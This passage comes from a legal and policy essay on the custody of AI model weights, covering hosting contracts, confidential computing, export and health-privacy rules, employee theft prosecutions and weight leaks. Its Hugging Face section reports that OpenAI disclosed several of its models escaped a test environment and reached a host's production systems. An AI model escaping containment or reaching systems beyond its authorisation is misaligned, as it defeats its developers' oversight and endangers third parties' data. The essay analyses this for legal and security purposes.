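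Deleting the weights would remove that danger but might also destroy the most valuable asset the developer's creditors could sell. In an American bankruptcy, the automatic stay, which stops others from interfering with the debtor's property, would probably prevent a host from deleting the weights without the court's permission. The developer and its host can avoid much of this difficulty by agreeing in advance on who pays for a secure shutdown, how long the host keeps the weights, and who can authorise their deletion. The developer has to set aside some of the money at the start, because its promise to pay later is worth little once it has failed.

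### The intrusion at Hugging Face

Hugging Face, a different kind of host, stores models for a great many people and companies. Many of them publish their weights for anyone to download, while others keep theirs private. According to Anthropic, OpenAI disclosed on 21 July 2026 that several of its models had escaped from a test environment and accessed Hugging Face's production infrastructure, the systems that run its live service.

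An intruder could alter the public weights that other people download, and could alter or copy private weights. Access to production systems could include access to private weights, but a host can protect stored files with separate permissions and keys. OpenAI's disclosure, as Anthropic describes it, therefore neither establishes nor rules out that OpenAI's models read or copied anyone's private weights.

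Who had to be told about the intrusion depends on what the intruders reached. Under EU data protection law, a host that processes personal data for a customer must tell the customer about a breach without undue delay, and the customer generally has 72 hours to notify the regulator. American states have their own laws on leaks of personal details such as Social Security numbers. A private model could come under the European rules if its weights contain personal data that someone could extract. If a model contains no such data, these laws would not entitle its owner to be told, and the owner would depend on its contract with the host unless one of the newer security statutes applied.

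Prompt notice of a breach is one of the more useful terms a model's owner can put in a hosting contract. An owner that learns within hours that its weights were copied can change its keys, search for the files and ask a court to block publication while the weights are still secret. If the host waits to give notice until it is certain which files the intruder took, the weights may already be public.

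## Holding weights without the key

A developer that does not fully trust its host can encrypt the weights and keep the key, so that a technician who copies the stored file cannot read it. This is fairly easy while the weights are on a disk. But a running model needs its weights in readable form, and hiding them from the people who run the machine takes special hardware. Encryption also raises a legal question, because a host that cannot read a file may argue that it never had custody of anything worth guarding.

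### Encryption at rest, in transit and in use

Companies have long used encryption at rest, which protects files on a disk, and encryption in transit, which protects data as it crosses a network. Kerner (2026), in *Cohere's Model Vault now encrypts AI inference*, points out that this protection ends when a model processes a prompt, because the prompt then sits in memory as plain text. The weights are exposed in the same way. There are ways to compute on data while it stays encrypted, but according to Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025), they were not yet practical for large models.

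Encryption in use, usually called confidential computing, relies on the chip instead. *AMD SEV-SNP* (Asad, McClurg and Woodhead, 2026) describes the chip maker AMD's version. A small security processor on the chip creates a separate key for each virtual machine (a software-defined computer that may share its hardware with others). The chip encrypts data it sends to memory and decrypts it on the way back. The host's control software can still start, pause and stop the virtual machine but never gets the key.

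Large models run mostly on graphics chips, so the protection must cover those too. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) reports that on NVIDIA's Blackwell systems it covers the weights in the main processor, in the graphics chips' memory and on the links between them. In October 2026 NVIDIA launched a version for "bare metal" servers, which a customer rents whole. Sina's *英伟达扩展机密计算服务，新增裸金属部署选项保护AI模型与数据* (2026) reports that this version lets frontier developers run sensitive work on other companies' machines while protecting the model.

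### How the key reaches the machine

A deployment of this kind goes roughly as follows:

1. The developer encrypts the weights and gives the host the encrypted files, along with a locked-down copy of the software that will run the model.
2. The host starts that software on approved hardware. As it loads, the security processor computes a fingerprint of it and signs a report containing the fingerprint. The signing key derives from secrets that the manufacturer set in the chip.
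3. The software sends the report to a key service, together with a temporary public key. The graphics chips supply a report of their own.
4. The key service checks the signatures against the manufacturers' certificates and compares the fingerprint with the developer's approved list.
5. If everything matches, the service encrypts the weights' key with the temporary public key, so that only the protected machine can recover it.
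6. The machine decrypts the weights inside protected memory and starts answering users.

The signed report, called an attestation, proves which software the machine loaded, but not that the software is safe. If the host wrote that software, the developer cannot be sure it has no hidden way to send the weights out. Pattern Labs and Anthropic therefore want every party to be able to inspect the source code, and suggest that each party build the program itself and compare the result with the published version. Kerner reports that Cohere, an AI company whose product keeps customers' data hidden from Cohere itself, plans to publish its code for the same reason.

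Whether the developer must trust the host depends on who runs the key service. The most convenient choice is the host's own service, in an account that belongs to the developer, but the host has physical and network access to that service and could use it to decrypt the weights. The developer can avoid this by running the service on its own machines. It must then build the service securely and check attestations correctly, and Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that both are hard. They read RAND's recommendations for its top two security levels as requiring a third arrangement, in which the hardware creates the key inside the protected environment and the key never leaves.

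NVIDIA's *Trust & Threat Model* sets out which party to trust with what. In simplified form:

| Party | Trusted for | Not trusted with |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Approving the software and protecting the model | The customer's systems, stored data or logs |
| Customer that supplies the data | Deciding what data may enter and what the service may log | Readable weights, keys or model internals |
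| Host | Keeping the service available and launching it correctly | Readable weights, keys or decrypted memory |
| Supplier of the confidential-computing software | A correct implementation, including security updates | Keys in live use, unless it runs the key service |
| Key-release authority | Applying the release policy correctly and auditing it | Administration of the host's machines, by default |

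The scheme works only if the host and the key-release authority are separate in practice. A host that does both jobs has the encrypted file and the means to decrypt it. Even with separation, an administrator at the key service can still release the key, and NVIDIA lists a compromised key-release administrator among the things its design does not protect against. A developer's administrator who can edit the release policy poses a similar risk, because that person can effectively read the weights even if they have never requested the key.

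### Chip makers and physical access

Everyone in this arrangement has to trust the chip maker. For AMD's design, Asad and colleagues say this means trusting that AMD has built no back doors into the silicon, keeps its root keys secure, and has left no exploitable flaws in the security processor's software. They describe the result as swapping trust in many parties for "concentrated trust in one". This is probably a good trade, since a chip maker has less reason than a rival developer to want the weights. But a flaw at the chip maker could affect every host at once, and a developer that rents its machines may have no contract with the chip maker.

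*Narrowing the Gap between TEEs Threat Model and Deployment Strategies* (2025) notes that AMD and Intel both exclude sophisticated physical attacks from the threats their trusted execution environments (TEEs) are meant to stop, so users have to trust the machine's location. NVIDIA excludes physical attacks as well. University researchers have published physical attacks that defeat current protections, a trend covered in Georgia Tech's *New Physical Attacks are Quickly Diluting Secure Enclave Defenses*.

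Chip makers do not treat these results as product failures. Intel's *TEE.fail* (2025) states that the latest research does not change the company's position that such attacks are out of scope. Asad and colleagues agree with this exclusion because an attacker needs specialised equipment and possession of the running machine. That is a reasonable answer to a bank worried about a hacked cloud account, but it is much less reassuring to a developer worried about its host's own management, who have the machines and can buy the equipment. Nobody in the dispute over Anthropic's policy settled the technical question of whether those managers could extract a frontier model's weights from well-guarded hardware.

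The designs also require a developer to trust a company in one role but not in another. *C8s* (2026), which describes a system for running protected software across many machines, assumes that the cloud company can be trusted to keep the hardware but not to operate the software. This makes sense if the danger is one dishonest software administrator, but less so if it is an executive in charge of both the hardware and the software.

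*Proof of Cloud* (2025) proposes a way for a machine to prove which data centre it is in. A developer could then withhold its key from any machine outside an approved site, which would help against someone who moves the work to a less secure building. But the proposal assumes that the cloud company's own site is trustworthy.

According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, RAND's top two security levels call for protected environments that also resist physical attack. Chips whose makers exclude such attacks from their security guarantees cannot meet that requirement alone, so they also need guards, cameras and locked cabinets, all of which the host controls. The experts consulted for *AI Security Priorities* ranked confidential computing fourth in importance among areas for further work and a tamper-proof module for weights eighth, so they evidently did not consider the problem solved. The company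 OPAQUE has since published an open standard, the Weight Custody Manifest, for locking weights to approved hardware. *A new open standard locks AI weights to approved hardware* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the public demonstration used synthetic evidence and no real chips.

### Two official answers on ciphertext

No court appears to have decided whether a host that holds only encrypted weights has legal custody of them. Two American agencies have considered similar questions about encrypted data and reached opposite conclusions.

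HHS, the US health department, considers a cloud company bound by the health-privacy rules even if it stores only encrypted patient records and has no key. Cloud companies and their customers argued about this until the department issued guidance in 2016, according to ZwillGen's *HIPAA and the Cloud* (2016). The test is whether the company receives or maintains electronic patient information on behalf of a hospital, an insurer or another body covered by the rules, or one of their contractors.

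The department's reason is that patients need more from their records than secrecy. Encryption does not stop malware from corrupting a record, and it does not keep the record available in an emergency. It also does not replace locks on the server room. But HHS does adjust the duties for what it calls a "no-view" service:

- The customer can take over the job of checking who may read the records, if the two sides agree. The host must still control who can use the administrative tools that run its systems.
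- The host is not responsible for a failure that is solely the customer's doing.
- If someone takes records that the customer or host encrypted to the department's standard, and the key is safe, the host does not have to report a breach. If the encryption was too weak or the key was taken as well, it generally does.
- The host may not block the customer's access to the records. A patient's doctor may need them, even if the hospital is behind on its bills.

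The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) administers the main US export controls. Its *§ 734.18 Activities that are not exports, reexports, or transfers* exempts sending, taking or storing technology or software on four conditions. The material must be unclassified. The sender must secure it with end-to-end encryption. The encryption must meet the federal standard FIPS 140-2 or its successors, together with official guidance on managing keys, or be at least as effective. Nobody may intentionally store the material in a country under a US arms embargo, such as China. The defence trade regulations, as published on eCFR, contain a very similar exemption for technical data.

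Encryption is "end-to-end" under this rule only if the data stays encrypted from the sender's security boundary to the recipient's and nobody gives a third party the means of decrypting it. The sender and the recipient can be the same person, so a developer can store its own encrypted files abroad. BIS adds that the ability to access data in encrypted form does not itself count as a release or an export. A foreign technician who can open the storage system but has no key has therefore received nothing under this rule.

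If a foreign host runs the key service, the developer has arguably given a third party the means of decryption and lost the exemption. Running the model abroad, rather than just storing it there, raises a further difficulty because the weights must then exist abroad in readable form, if only inside a chip. The developer could argue that the protected machine lies within its own security boundary and that it has therefore sent the weights to itself, but the wording of the exemption doesn't clearly settle the point. Under § 734.19, as BIS publishes it, someone who hands over a key or other access information knowing that this will release controlled technology also needs the same authorisation as for passing on the technology itself.

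The two agencies differ because they are trying to prevent different harms. Export controls are meant to keep certain technology from certain people, and a person who holds a file they can't read learns nothing from it. Health-privacy law protects patients, who are harmed if a record leaks but also if it is lost or altered, and a record can be destroyed even if its holder can't read it.

Weights fall somewhere in between. A developer usually fears a leak most, which makes the export approach attractive, but it also needs the host to keep the model running and the files intact, and encryption leaves both tasks to the host. A host with only ciphertext therefore seems best described as having custody of the file but not of the secret. American courts have generally held banks to a bailee's duty of care over safe-deposit boxes because the boxes sit in their vaults, even though a bank cannot open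 a box alone and does not know what is inside. Encrypted weights on a host's disks are in a similar position, though a developer that argued this would still face all the objections to bailment of a file.

### Which duties move with the key

Neither set of rules generally governs what a host owes a developer. Together they still suggest a sensible division, which a contract could adopt:

| Duty | Key-holder | Host |
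|---|---|---|
| Confidentiality | Guard the key, approve the software and decide which machines may decrypt | Launch only the approved software on the approved hardware |
| Physical security | Refuse the key to sites it has not approved | Guard the building, the machines and the disks |
| Logging | Record each release of the key | Record who enters the site and who uses administrative tools |
| Notice | Report a lost key, and check for misuse after a theft | Report any theft of the encrypted file |
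| Deletion | Destroy the key and withdraw old permissions | Erase the file and its backups |

When only the developer holds the key, the duty of confidentiality shifts from the host to the developer more than any other duty does. If the technician used a maintenance login that the developer's own policy allowed to decrypt the files, the host can fairly say that the developer caused the leak. If the technician got the weights by tampering with a running machine, the host's physical security failed, and the developer's possession of the key does not excuse the host. Encryption would have done little to protect the files from the vendor's employee, who had permission to open them.

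The developer's and host's logs are of little use separately, because the developer can see when its service released a key, but only the host can tell who was in the room. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend logging every time the key service is used to decrypt weights. For especially dangerous models, they suggest keeping the service disconnected until someone needs it, which also makes an unexpected request easier to notice.

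The health department's exception to its notice requirement is a poor model for weights. It applies only if the key is safe, and a host that has no key may be unable to tell whether the thief has one. Stolen ciphertext also keeps its value, because a thief can store it until the key leaks or someone breaks the encryption. Patient records have the same weakness, but few of them are worth as much to a foreign state as a frontier model. A developer should probably require its host to report any theft of the encrypted file, even one that looks harmless, so that the developer can check its key records and change its keys. New keys protect future copies but not the stolen one.

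Destroying every copy of the key makes the remaining ciphertext unreadable, which is the best protection available if a host has gone bankrupt or stopped answering. The host should still erase the file, because this protection fails if someone has secretly copied the key or if the encryption is broken while the weights are still dangerous. When a developer retires a protected machine because of a security flaw, it should also withdraw that machine's permission to obtain the key. Otherwise an attacker could bring the flawed software back into use and get the key from the key service in the ordinary way.

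## Employees who handle their employer's weights

Encryption keeps weights from people without a key, but some employees must open the files to do their jobs. English law has dealt with dishonest employees for more than five centuries, and for most of that time the result depended on who legally possessed the goods when the employee took them.

### Custody and the old crimes

At common law, larceny meant taking goods out of someone else's possession without consent. A person who already had lawful possession could not commit it, so the crime did not cover most bailees. For example, a carrier who sold a customer's cloth broke his promise but did not take the cloth from anyone's possession.

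The Carrier's Case (1473) narrowed this excuse. A carrier who had agreed to take some bales to Southampton took them elsewhere, broke them open and kept the contents. The judges disagreed about why this should be a felony. The explanation that lasted was that the owner had handed over the closed bales but not their contents, so the carrier took the contents out of the owner's possession when he opened the bales. A host that breaks into a customer's encrypted weights is in much the same position as that carrier.

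Under English common law, a servant had only custody of the master's goods while the master kept legal possession, so a butler who ran off with the silver committed larceny. *R v Bazeley* (1799) exposed a gap in this rule. Bazeley, a clerk at a London bank, accepted a deposit, credited the customer with the full sum and pocketed a £100 note from it. The judges held that this was not larceny because the note had passed straight from the customer to the clerk, so the bank had never possessed it. If he had put the note in the bank's drawer before taking it, he would have committed larceny. Parliament responded the same year with an embezzlement statute that made it a felony for clerks and servants to keep what they received on their masters' behalf.

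The distinction between custody and possession once determined whether an employee had committed a crime, and which one. It matters much less to criminal law today. England's Theft Act 1968 protects anyone who has "possession or control" of property, and many American states have merged larceny and embezzlement into a single offence.

Copying fits none of these crimes, because they all involve the owner losing something. Under the 1968 Act a thief must intend to deprive the owner permanently, and an engineer who only copies weights has no such intention. In *Oxford v Moss* (1979), a Liverpool engineering student obtained an examination paper, intending to read it and return it. The court held that he had not stolen the information on it, because confidential information is not property under the Act. The university still had the paper but could hardly use it for an exam once a student had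 seen it. If the technician in the standing example used one of the host's portable drives, he stole the drive, but copying the weights onto it was not theft.

### Copied source code

American prosecutors faced the same difficulty with Sergey Aleynikov, a Goldman Sachs programmer. On his last day in June 2009, he encrypted more than 500,000 lines of the bank's high-speed trading code and uploaded them to a server in Germany. He later downloaded the code at home and took part of it to a meeting with his new employer. A jury convicted him under the National Stolen Property Act, which covers moving stolen goods across state lines, and the Economic Espionage Act of 1996, which made stealing trade secrets a federal crime. The judge sentenced him to 97 months in prison.

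The Second Circuit reversed both convictions in 2012. It held that the code was not "goods", because Aleynikov had taken nothing physical and Goldman could still use its own copy. The Economic Espionage Act conviction failed because the Act then covered only secrets relating to a product "produced for" or "placed in" interstate commerce, and Goldman did not intend to sell or license its trading system. The Act would likewise not have covered a frontier model that a developer kept for its own use. Congress amended the Act within the year, and it now covers secrets relating to any product or service used, or intended for use, in interstate or foreign commerce.

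New York then prosecuted Aleynikov under a state law from the 1960s that forbids making a "tangible reproduction" of secret scientific material. His lawyers argued that a digital copy is not tangible. In 2018 the state's highest court upheld his conviction, reasoning that code stored on a hard drive has a physical form and takes up space.

A federal court held that the copied code was not goods, and a state court held that the copy was tangible. The rulings can be reconciled because the state law concerns what the offender made, while the law of stolen goods concerns what the offender took. A law like New York's is more useful for weights, since the thief always makes a copy and usually takes no physical object.

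The Economic Espionage Act is now the main criminal law against employees who take weights. It covers anyone who copies, downloads, uploads or sends a trade secret without authorisation, even if the owner still has the original. But prosecutors must prove that the defendant meant the secret to benefit someone other than its owner economically, and intended or knew that this would injure the owner. A technician who plans to sell the weights meets that test. The vendor's employee, who gave them away, meets it less clearly. Prosecutors would argue that a free frontier model is an obvious economic benefit to everyone who downloads it. The employee could reply that the motive was political and had nothing to do with anyone's profit. The prosecutors probably have the stronger argument, though a jury might not agree.

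England has no general crime of stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors can use the Fraud Act 2006 against someone who is expected to safeguard another person's financial interests and dishonestly abuses that position, intending to make a gain or cause a loss. Under the National Security Act 2023, taking trade secrets for a foreign power carries up to 14 years in prison.

### Computer-crime law and staff with permission

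The main American law against hacking, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, also covers insiders who exceed their "authorized access". In *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), the Supreme Court read those words narrowly. Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, had searched a licence-plate database for a man who paid him, though police rules allowed searches only for law enforcement purposes. The court held, six to three, that he had not broken this law because he was entitled to use the database, whatever his reason. A person exceeds authorised access only by obtaining information from files, folders or databases that are off limits to them. The majority worried that the government's reading would make it a crime for employees to read the news on a work computer.

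The vendor's employee, who had full permission to open the weights, therefore seems to have committed no offence under this Act. The technician's position is unsettled, because the court expressly left open whether a contract or company policy can put a file off limits, or only a technical barrier can. A developer or host can avoid the question by giving maintenance staff logins that do not open customers' files, which also improves security.

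England's Computer Misuse Act and California's computer-crime statute both reach further than the federal statute. In 1999 the House of Lords held that, under the English act, permission to see some data is not permission to see other data of the same kind. The case concerned an American Express employee who looked up accounts outside those assigned to her. California's statute punishes anyone who knowingly accesses a computer system and takes or copies data from it without permission. In *United States v. Christensen* (2015), the Ninth Circuit held that this covers people who misuse valid logins. Several leading developers are based in California, so its statute could matter more to them than the federal one.

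| Law | The host's technician | The vendor's employee |
|---|---|---|
| Larceny, embezzlement and English theft | No, apart from any drive he took | No |
| Economic Espionage Act | Yes, if he meant someone to profit | Probably, if a free model counts as an economic benefit |
| Computer Fraud and Abuse Act | Unsettled | No |
| California's computer-crime statute | Probably | Probably |
| English fraud by abuse of position | Possibly | Probably, if he meant to cause the developer a loss |

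### The conviction of Linwei Ding

The leading prosecution of an AI company's employee concerned designs for data centres. Google hired Linwei Ding in 2019 as a software engineer to work on the software that runs its supercomputers. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Superseding Indictment* (2025), he uploaded more than 1,000 confidential files to a personal cloud account between May 2022 and May 2023. The files described Google's own AI chips, the machines it builds with both those and purchased chips, the software that makes thousands of chips work together, and a custom network card. The indictment lists seven categories of trade secret, none of which is model weights. Ding's job gave him permission to see this kind of material.

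Google had a system that monitored certain transfers out of its network. Ding copied text from the source files into Apple Notes on his work laptop, converted the notes to PDFs and uploaded those, which the indictment says helped him avoid immediate detection. *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer's AI secrets case* (Courthouse News) gives the government's count as 1,255 documents and roughly 14,000 pages. A thief could not move two terabytes of weights through a note-taking program, but one who knows what the monitoring covers will look for another way around it.

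While Ding was still at Google, a Chinese start-up offered him a job as chief technology officer, and he then founded another company, Zhisuan, in Shanghai. In December 2023 Google noticed a new upload and questioned him. He said he wanted a record of his own work, and signed a statement that he had deleted everything. Google searched his earlier activity only at the end of that month, 19 months after the first upload, when it had learned that he had presented himself to investors in Beijing as Zhisuan's chief executive.

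In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of stealing trade secrets and seven of economic espionage. The espionage offence requires proof that the defendant intended or knew that the theft would benefit a foreign government or a body connected with one. Before the trial, Judge Vince Chhabria had ruled that the foreign government need not have sponsored or coordinated the theft, as Courthouse News reported. After the trial he had doubts about the timing, because Ding had finished uploading by the spring of 2023 but the evidence that he wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from that autumn. In August the judge threw out the espionage convictions and let the theft convictions stand, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). He had already found "overwhelming evidence" that Ding meant to benefit himself and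 Zhisuan, in an order quoted in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding loses bid for acquittal, new US trial* (2026).

This reasoning matters for weights because a thief may copy them first and find a buyer later. If the technician copied the weights in January and approached a foreign intelligence service in June, prosecutors might be unable to treat the copying as espionage. They could still charge the sale, since the statute also covers delivering a secret, but they would have to argue that case to the jury. In Ding's trial, the government relied on the uploads and, in the judge's view, never argued that his December 2023 downloads were a separate theft.

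The judge sentenced Ding on 1 September 2026 to one day less than a year in prison. He also ordered two years of supervised release and nearly $190,000 in restitution, according to Miller's *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets* (2026). Each theft count carried a maximum of ten years. Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial* quotes the judge calling the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", which may help to explain the leniency. The Justice Department has appealed to reinstate the espionage convictions, according to ABC News' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his own conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*.

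Ding's lawyers argued at trial that the documents were not trade secrets, and that Google and prosecutors were treating breaches of the company's staff rules as crimes. "You can be a bad employee," one of them told the jury, according to Bloomberg Government's *Google Engineer Disputes AI Secrets in China Espionage Trial* (2026). The jury rejected this defense for Ding's documents, and it would be harder to make for the weights of a closed frontier model.

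### Two accusations from rival laboratories

In August 2025 xAI sued Xuechen Li, an engineer who had worked on its Grok models. It alleged that he copied confidential files from his work laptop to his own systems shortly before resigning to join OpenAI, and that he renamed files and deleted logs to hide the copying. xAI also said that he had sold about $7 million of its shares and, when confronted, had admitted taking files. These are allegations, not findings. In September federal judge Rita Lin temporarily barred Li from generative AI work at OpenAI.

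A court order of this kind can be more useful to a developer than a prosecution, because it comes within days. It can require the employee to hand over devices and passwords while the files are still secret, whereas the jury in Ding's case gave its verdict nearly four years after the first upload. But the order depends on the developer finding out in time and the employee obeying.

The other case concerns a hidden audio recorder, with no allegation that anyone took weights. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) describes how OpenAI staff found the recorder on 30 September in the back of a television in an executive conference room. On 9 October the FBI arrested Abdulrahman Alfozan, an OpenAI engineer who was not authorized to attend meetings there. Prosecutors charged him with using or trying to use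 a device to intercept oral communications, which carries up to five years in prison. In *The charged OpenAI engineer had a one-way ticket out of the US*, Constantin (2026) reported OpenAI's statement that no weights, source code or customer data were taken, and noted that prosecutors had not alleged that any foreign government directed him.

Alfozan pleaded not guilty in November, and the trial should begin in January 2027, according to 凤凰网's *交100万美元保释金，戴电子脚镣！OpenAI窃听案嫌犯获释* (2026). In a successful motion for his release on a $1 million bond, his lawyer stated that prosecutors had admitted finding "no new evidence" for the theory that he was stealing trade secrets. Prosecutors replied that the investigation was not over, according to Bot Mutiny's *Judge Allows Release of Alfozan, Accused of Bugging OpenAI Conference Room* (2026). The charge concerns conversations and would be the same at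 any company. Commentators are wrong to cite the case as weight theft, though a recording of executives discussing security could help someone who wanted the weights.

### Not taking and guarding

These laws all forbid employees to take or misuse what they handle, but none requires employees to protect it from other people. Copying the weights breaks the duty not to take them. An engineer who leaves an unlocked laptop containing the weights on a train has not taken them, but may have broken a duty to guard them.

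An employee's duty not to take weights comes from trade secret law and the general duty of loyalty to an employer, and most technology companies also write it into the employment contract. Google's employment agreement, as quoted in the indictment, required Ding to hold confidential information "in strict confidence", to use it only for Google's benefit and to keep no copies after leaving. Under one federal exception that matters in AI, an employee may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a government official or a lawyer solely to report a suspected crime or other breach of the law. The exception would let a worried engineer describe a dangerous model to a regulator, but it would not protect an engineer who posted the weights publicly as evidence.

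A duty to guard depends much more on the contract. Google's code of conduct told staff to "take steps to keep our trade secrets" secret, which requires action. The Ding case shows what this duty might involve. On three days in December 2023, while Ding was in China, a colleague scanned Ding's badge at the office entrance so that he appeared to be at work. The colleague told Google that Ding had asked for this. The indictment names only Ding as a defendant, and nothing in it suggests that the colleague took any files or knew that Ding had. But Google checked badge records, among other things, for signs of theft, so the favour weakened a protection that the colleague was supposed to support.

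Even without such a clause, employees owe their employer some care. In *Lister v Romford Ice* (1957), the House of Lords held that a lorry driver who reversed into a fellow worker had broken an implied promise to his employer to drive carefully, and had to repay what the accident cost the employer. California's Labor Code makes employees liable to their employers for "a culpable degree of negligence". An engineer who carelessly lost the weights could therefore in theory owe the developer billions. But no engineer could pay that much, and employers very rarely bring such claims, so the realistic penalty is dismissal.

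Carelessness with weights is not normally a crime, because trade secret theft requires knowledge and intent. American law is stricter about national defence information, and someone who loses a document through gross negligence can go to prison. Applying the same rule to frontier weights would frighten staff into taking care, but it would also discourage them from reporting their own mistakes, and a developer needs to hear about a lost laptop within minutes. Careless sharing can also break export rules, since letting a foreign colleague open the files may count as an export.

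Employees have only a limited duty to guard their employer's weights because they have bare custody of them. Someone with bare custody is not a bailee, so the heavier duties of possession stay with the employer, who chooses the locks and decides who gets a login. Developers that take security seriously do not depend on each engineer's vigilance. Anthropic, for example, requires a second employee to approve access to weights. This rule works only if the second employee reads the request, so it gives that employee a small duty to guard the weights.

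### When the employer answers for the thief

If a host's or vendor's employee steals the weights, the developer will want that company to pay. English courts can hold an employer liable for an employee's wrong even if the employer was not at fault. This is called vicarious liability, and it applies only if the wrong is closely enough connected with the employee's job.

The facts of *WM Morrison Supermarkets v Various Claimants* (2020) closely resemble those of the vendor's employee. Andrew Skelton, an internal auditor at the supermarket chain Morrisons, resented a disciplinary warning. In late 2013 the company gave him its whole workforce's payroll data to pass to its outside auditors. He did so but kept a copy. He then posted the details of nearly 100,000 employees on a public website, trying to frame a colleague, and sent them to newspapers. More than 9,000 employees sued Morrisons, and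 two courts held it liable.

The Supreme Court unanimously disagreed. It accepted that Skelton could not have leaked the data if his job had not given him access to it, but held that this was not enough to make his employer liable. His task was to send the data to the auditors, not to publish it. He was pursuing a grudge against his employer rather than doing its business, even badly. The Supreme Court considered this motive highly material, although the court below had thought it irrelevant.

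On this reasoning, a vendor is not vicariously liable to the developer if its employee posts the weights out of spite or conviction. The host has a stronger defence, because its technician had no task that involved the contents of the files.

The bailment rule points to the opposite result for the vendor. In *Morris v CW Martin*, the employee who stole the fur was not doing the cleaning firm's business either, but the firm still had to pay because it had put him in charge of the fur. One explanation is that a bailee owes the owner its own duty, which it cannot escape by giving the work to someone dishonest. But the House of Lords also relied on *Morris* in 2001, when it held a children's home liable for a warden who abused the boys in his care, so the case cannot be only about goods. That leaves only a fine difference from *Morrison*, where Skelton also had charge of something valuable for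 a time. The best distinction is probably that the cleaning firm had accepted the fur to look after it for its owner, whereas Morrisons held the payroll data for its own purposes.

If that is right, a vendor that accepts a developer's weights under a promise to protect them looks more like the cleaning firm than the supermarket. But English law does not recognise bailment of a file. A developer in England may therefore be unable to rely on the more favourable rule, because it covers only objects, and be left with the rule for data, which favours the vendor.

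To decide whether an employer is liable for an employee's wrong, most American courts ask whether the employee acted at least partly to serve the employer, which a thief seldom does. California courts instead ask whether the wrong was a foreseeable outgrowth of the job. Even under this seemingly broader test, the state's Supreme Court held in 1995 that a hospital was not vicariously liable for an ultrasound technician who assaulted a patient during an examination, because the job had merely given him the opportunity. A host would likewise argue that a maintenance login merely gave its employee the opportunity to steal the weights.

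The developer usually has a simpler claim, because a company that promises confidentiality can only keep that promise through its staff. If the vendor's contract prohibits it from disclosing the weights and its employee posts them online, the vendor has probably broken the contract, whatever the employee's motive. A promise only to use reasonable security protects the developer less, because the developer then has to show what the vendor did wrong. Morrisons' employees had failed to show that the company's own security lapses caused the leak. A developer that wants its vendor to be liable for dishonest staff should include that liability in the contract and check that the liability cap doesn't undo it.

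xAI also sued OpenAI, alleging that it had poached staff to get at xAI's secrets. In February 2026 Judge Lin dismissed the first version of that claim but allowed xAI to try again. Most of the allegations concerned the departing employees, and xAI had alleged too little about OpenAI's own conduct. Hiring someone who has taken files is not itself misappropriation, but a laboratory that used a rival's weights brought by a new recruit would find it very hard to claim ignorance.

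## Contractors, licensees and outside testers

Developers also share their models with people they do not employ. Some receive a copy of the weights so they can run or adapt the model themselves. Most customers and testers get access to the model without a copy of the weights. Others may never use the model but learn secrets about it, such as how the developer trains it or where its defences are weak.

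Contracts usually ask for different things in each case:

| What the outsider has | Who might have it | What it normally promises | What the developer can do after a breach |
|---|---|---|---|
| A copy of the weights | A customer with its own machines; a vendor that adapts the model | To use the copy only as agreed, pass it to nobody, store it securely and delete it at the end | Sue, but not recall the file |
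| Access only | Model-service customers; most testers; people who rate a model's answers | To use the account only for the agreed work, share it with nobody and not try to extract the model | Close the account |
| Other secrets | Data suppliers; reviewers of safety reports | To keep the information secret, use it only for the job and return or delete documents | Change passwords and locations, but not take back know-how |

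Developers rarely publish the negotiated versions of these promises. The terms depend on bargaining power and price, and someone who gets weights free for research may promise very little about security.

### LLaMA and Miqu

Meta announced its four LLaMA models in February 2023. It gave the weights free of charge to researchers whose applications it approved, under a licence for noncommercial research. The largest model had 65 billion weights, and the four together took up about 235 gigabytes. About a week after the announcement, someone posted a link on the message board 4chan for downloading the weights through BitTorrent, a system in which people who download a file pass pieces of it to each other.

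Meta sent copyright takedown notices to sites that hosted copies or download tools, including GitHub and Hugging Face. Under American law, a site that promptly removes what a notice identifies is protected from liability for its users' infringement. Most sites therefore comply without waiting for a court to decide whether the copyright exists, which helps a developer whose copyright in its weights is doubtful. But if the user objects, the site generally restores the material after about two weeks unless the copyright owner has sued. A notice also does little against BitTorrent, because the downloaders hold the copies. A week after the leak, a programmer released free software that could run the smaller models on a laptop.

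Meta never publicly identified the leaker, and no court appears to have held anyone liable. Meta later said it had received more than 100,000 requests for access, so the leaker might have been hard to find. In June 2023 two US senators wrote to Meta criticising how it had released the model. The following month Meta published the weights of the successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download and use commercially, so a lawsuit over the first version would by then have protected very little.

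The second leak came from a customer. In January 2024 an anonymous user posted a model called "Miqu" on Hugging Face, and people who tried it noticed that its answers resembled those of models from the French developer Mistral. Mistral's chief executive, Arthur Mensch, confirmed within days that an "over-enthusiastic employee" of an early customer had leaked it. The files contained a compressed, watermarked version of an older Mistral model, which the company had built by retraining Llama 2.

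Mensch left a comment on the Hugging Face page suggesting that the poster consider crediting Mistral, but he didn't ask for the files to be taken down. Mistral did not publicly name the customer or announce a lawsuit, and again no court appears to have held anyone liable.

Mistral was in a better position to sue than Meta because it knew which customer the leak had come from, and a watermark can help to prove that. But it had less reason to sue, since the model was out of date, the leak probably did little harm, and suing an early customer would have worried others. Neither case therefore shows how a court would treat a vendor that leaked a current frontier model after promising to protect it. Both show that once a file is public, the developer's claim for money is mostly against whoever first let it out, and is worth little if that person cannot be identified or cannot pay.

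### OpenAI's weights at Los Alamos

A developer can hand over a copy under much tighter control. In January 2025 OpenAI announced that it would work with Microsoft to put one of its reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Researchers there and at two other American nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it.

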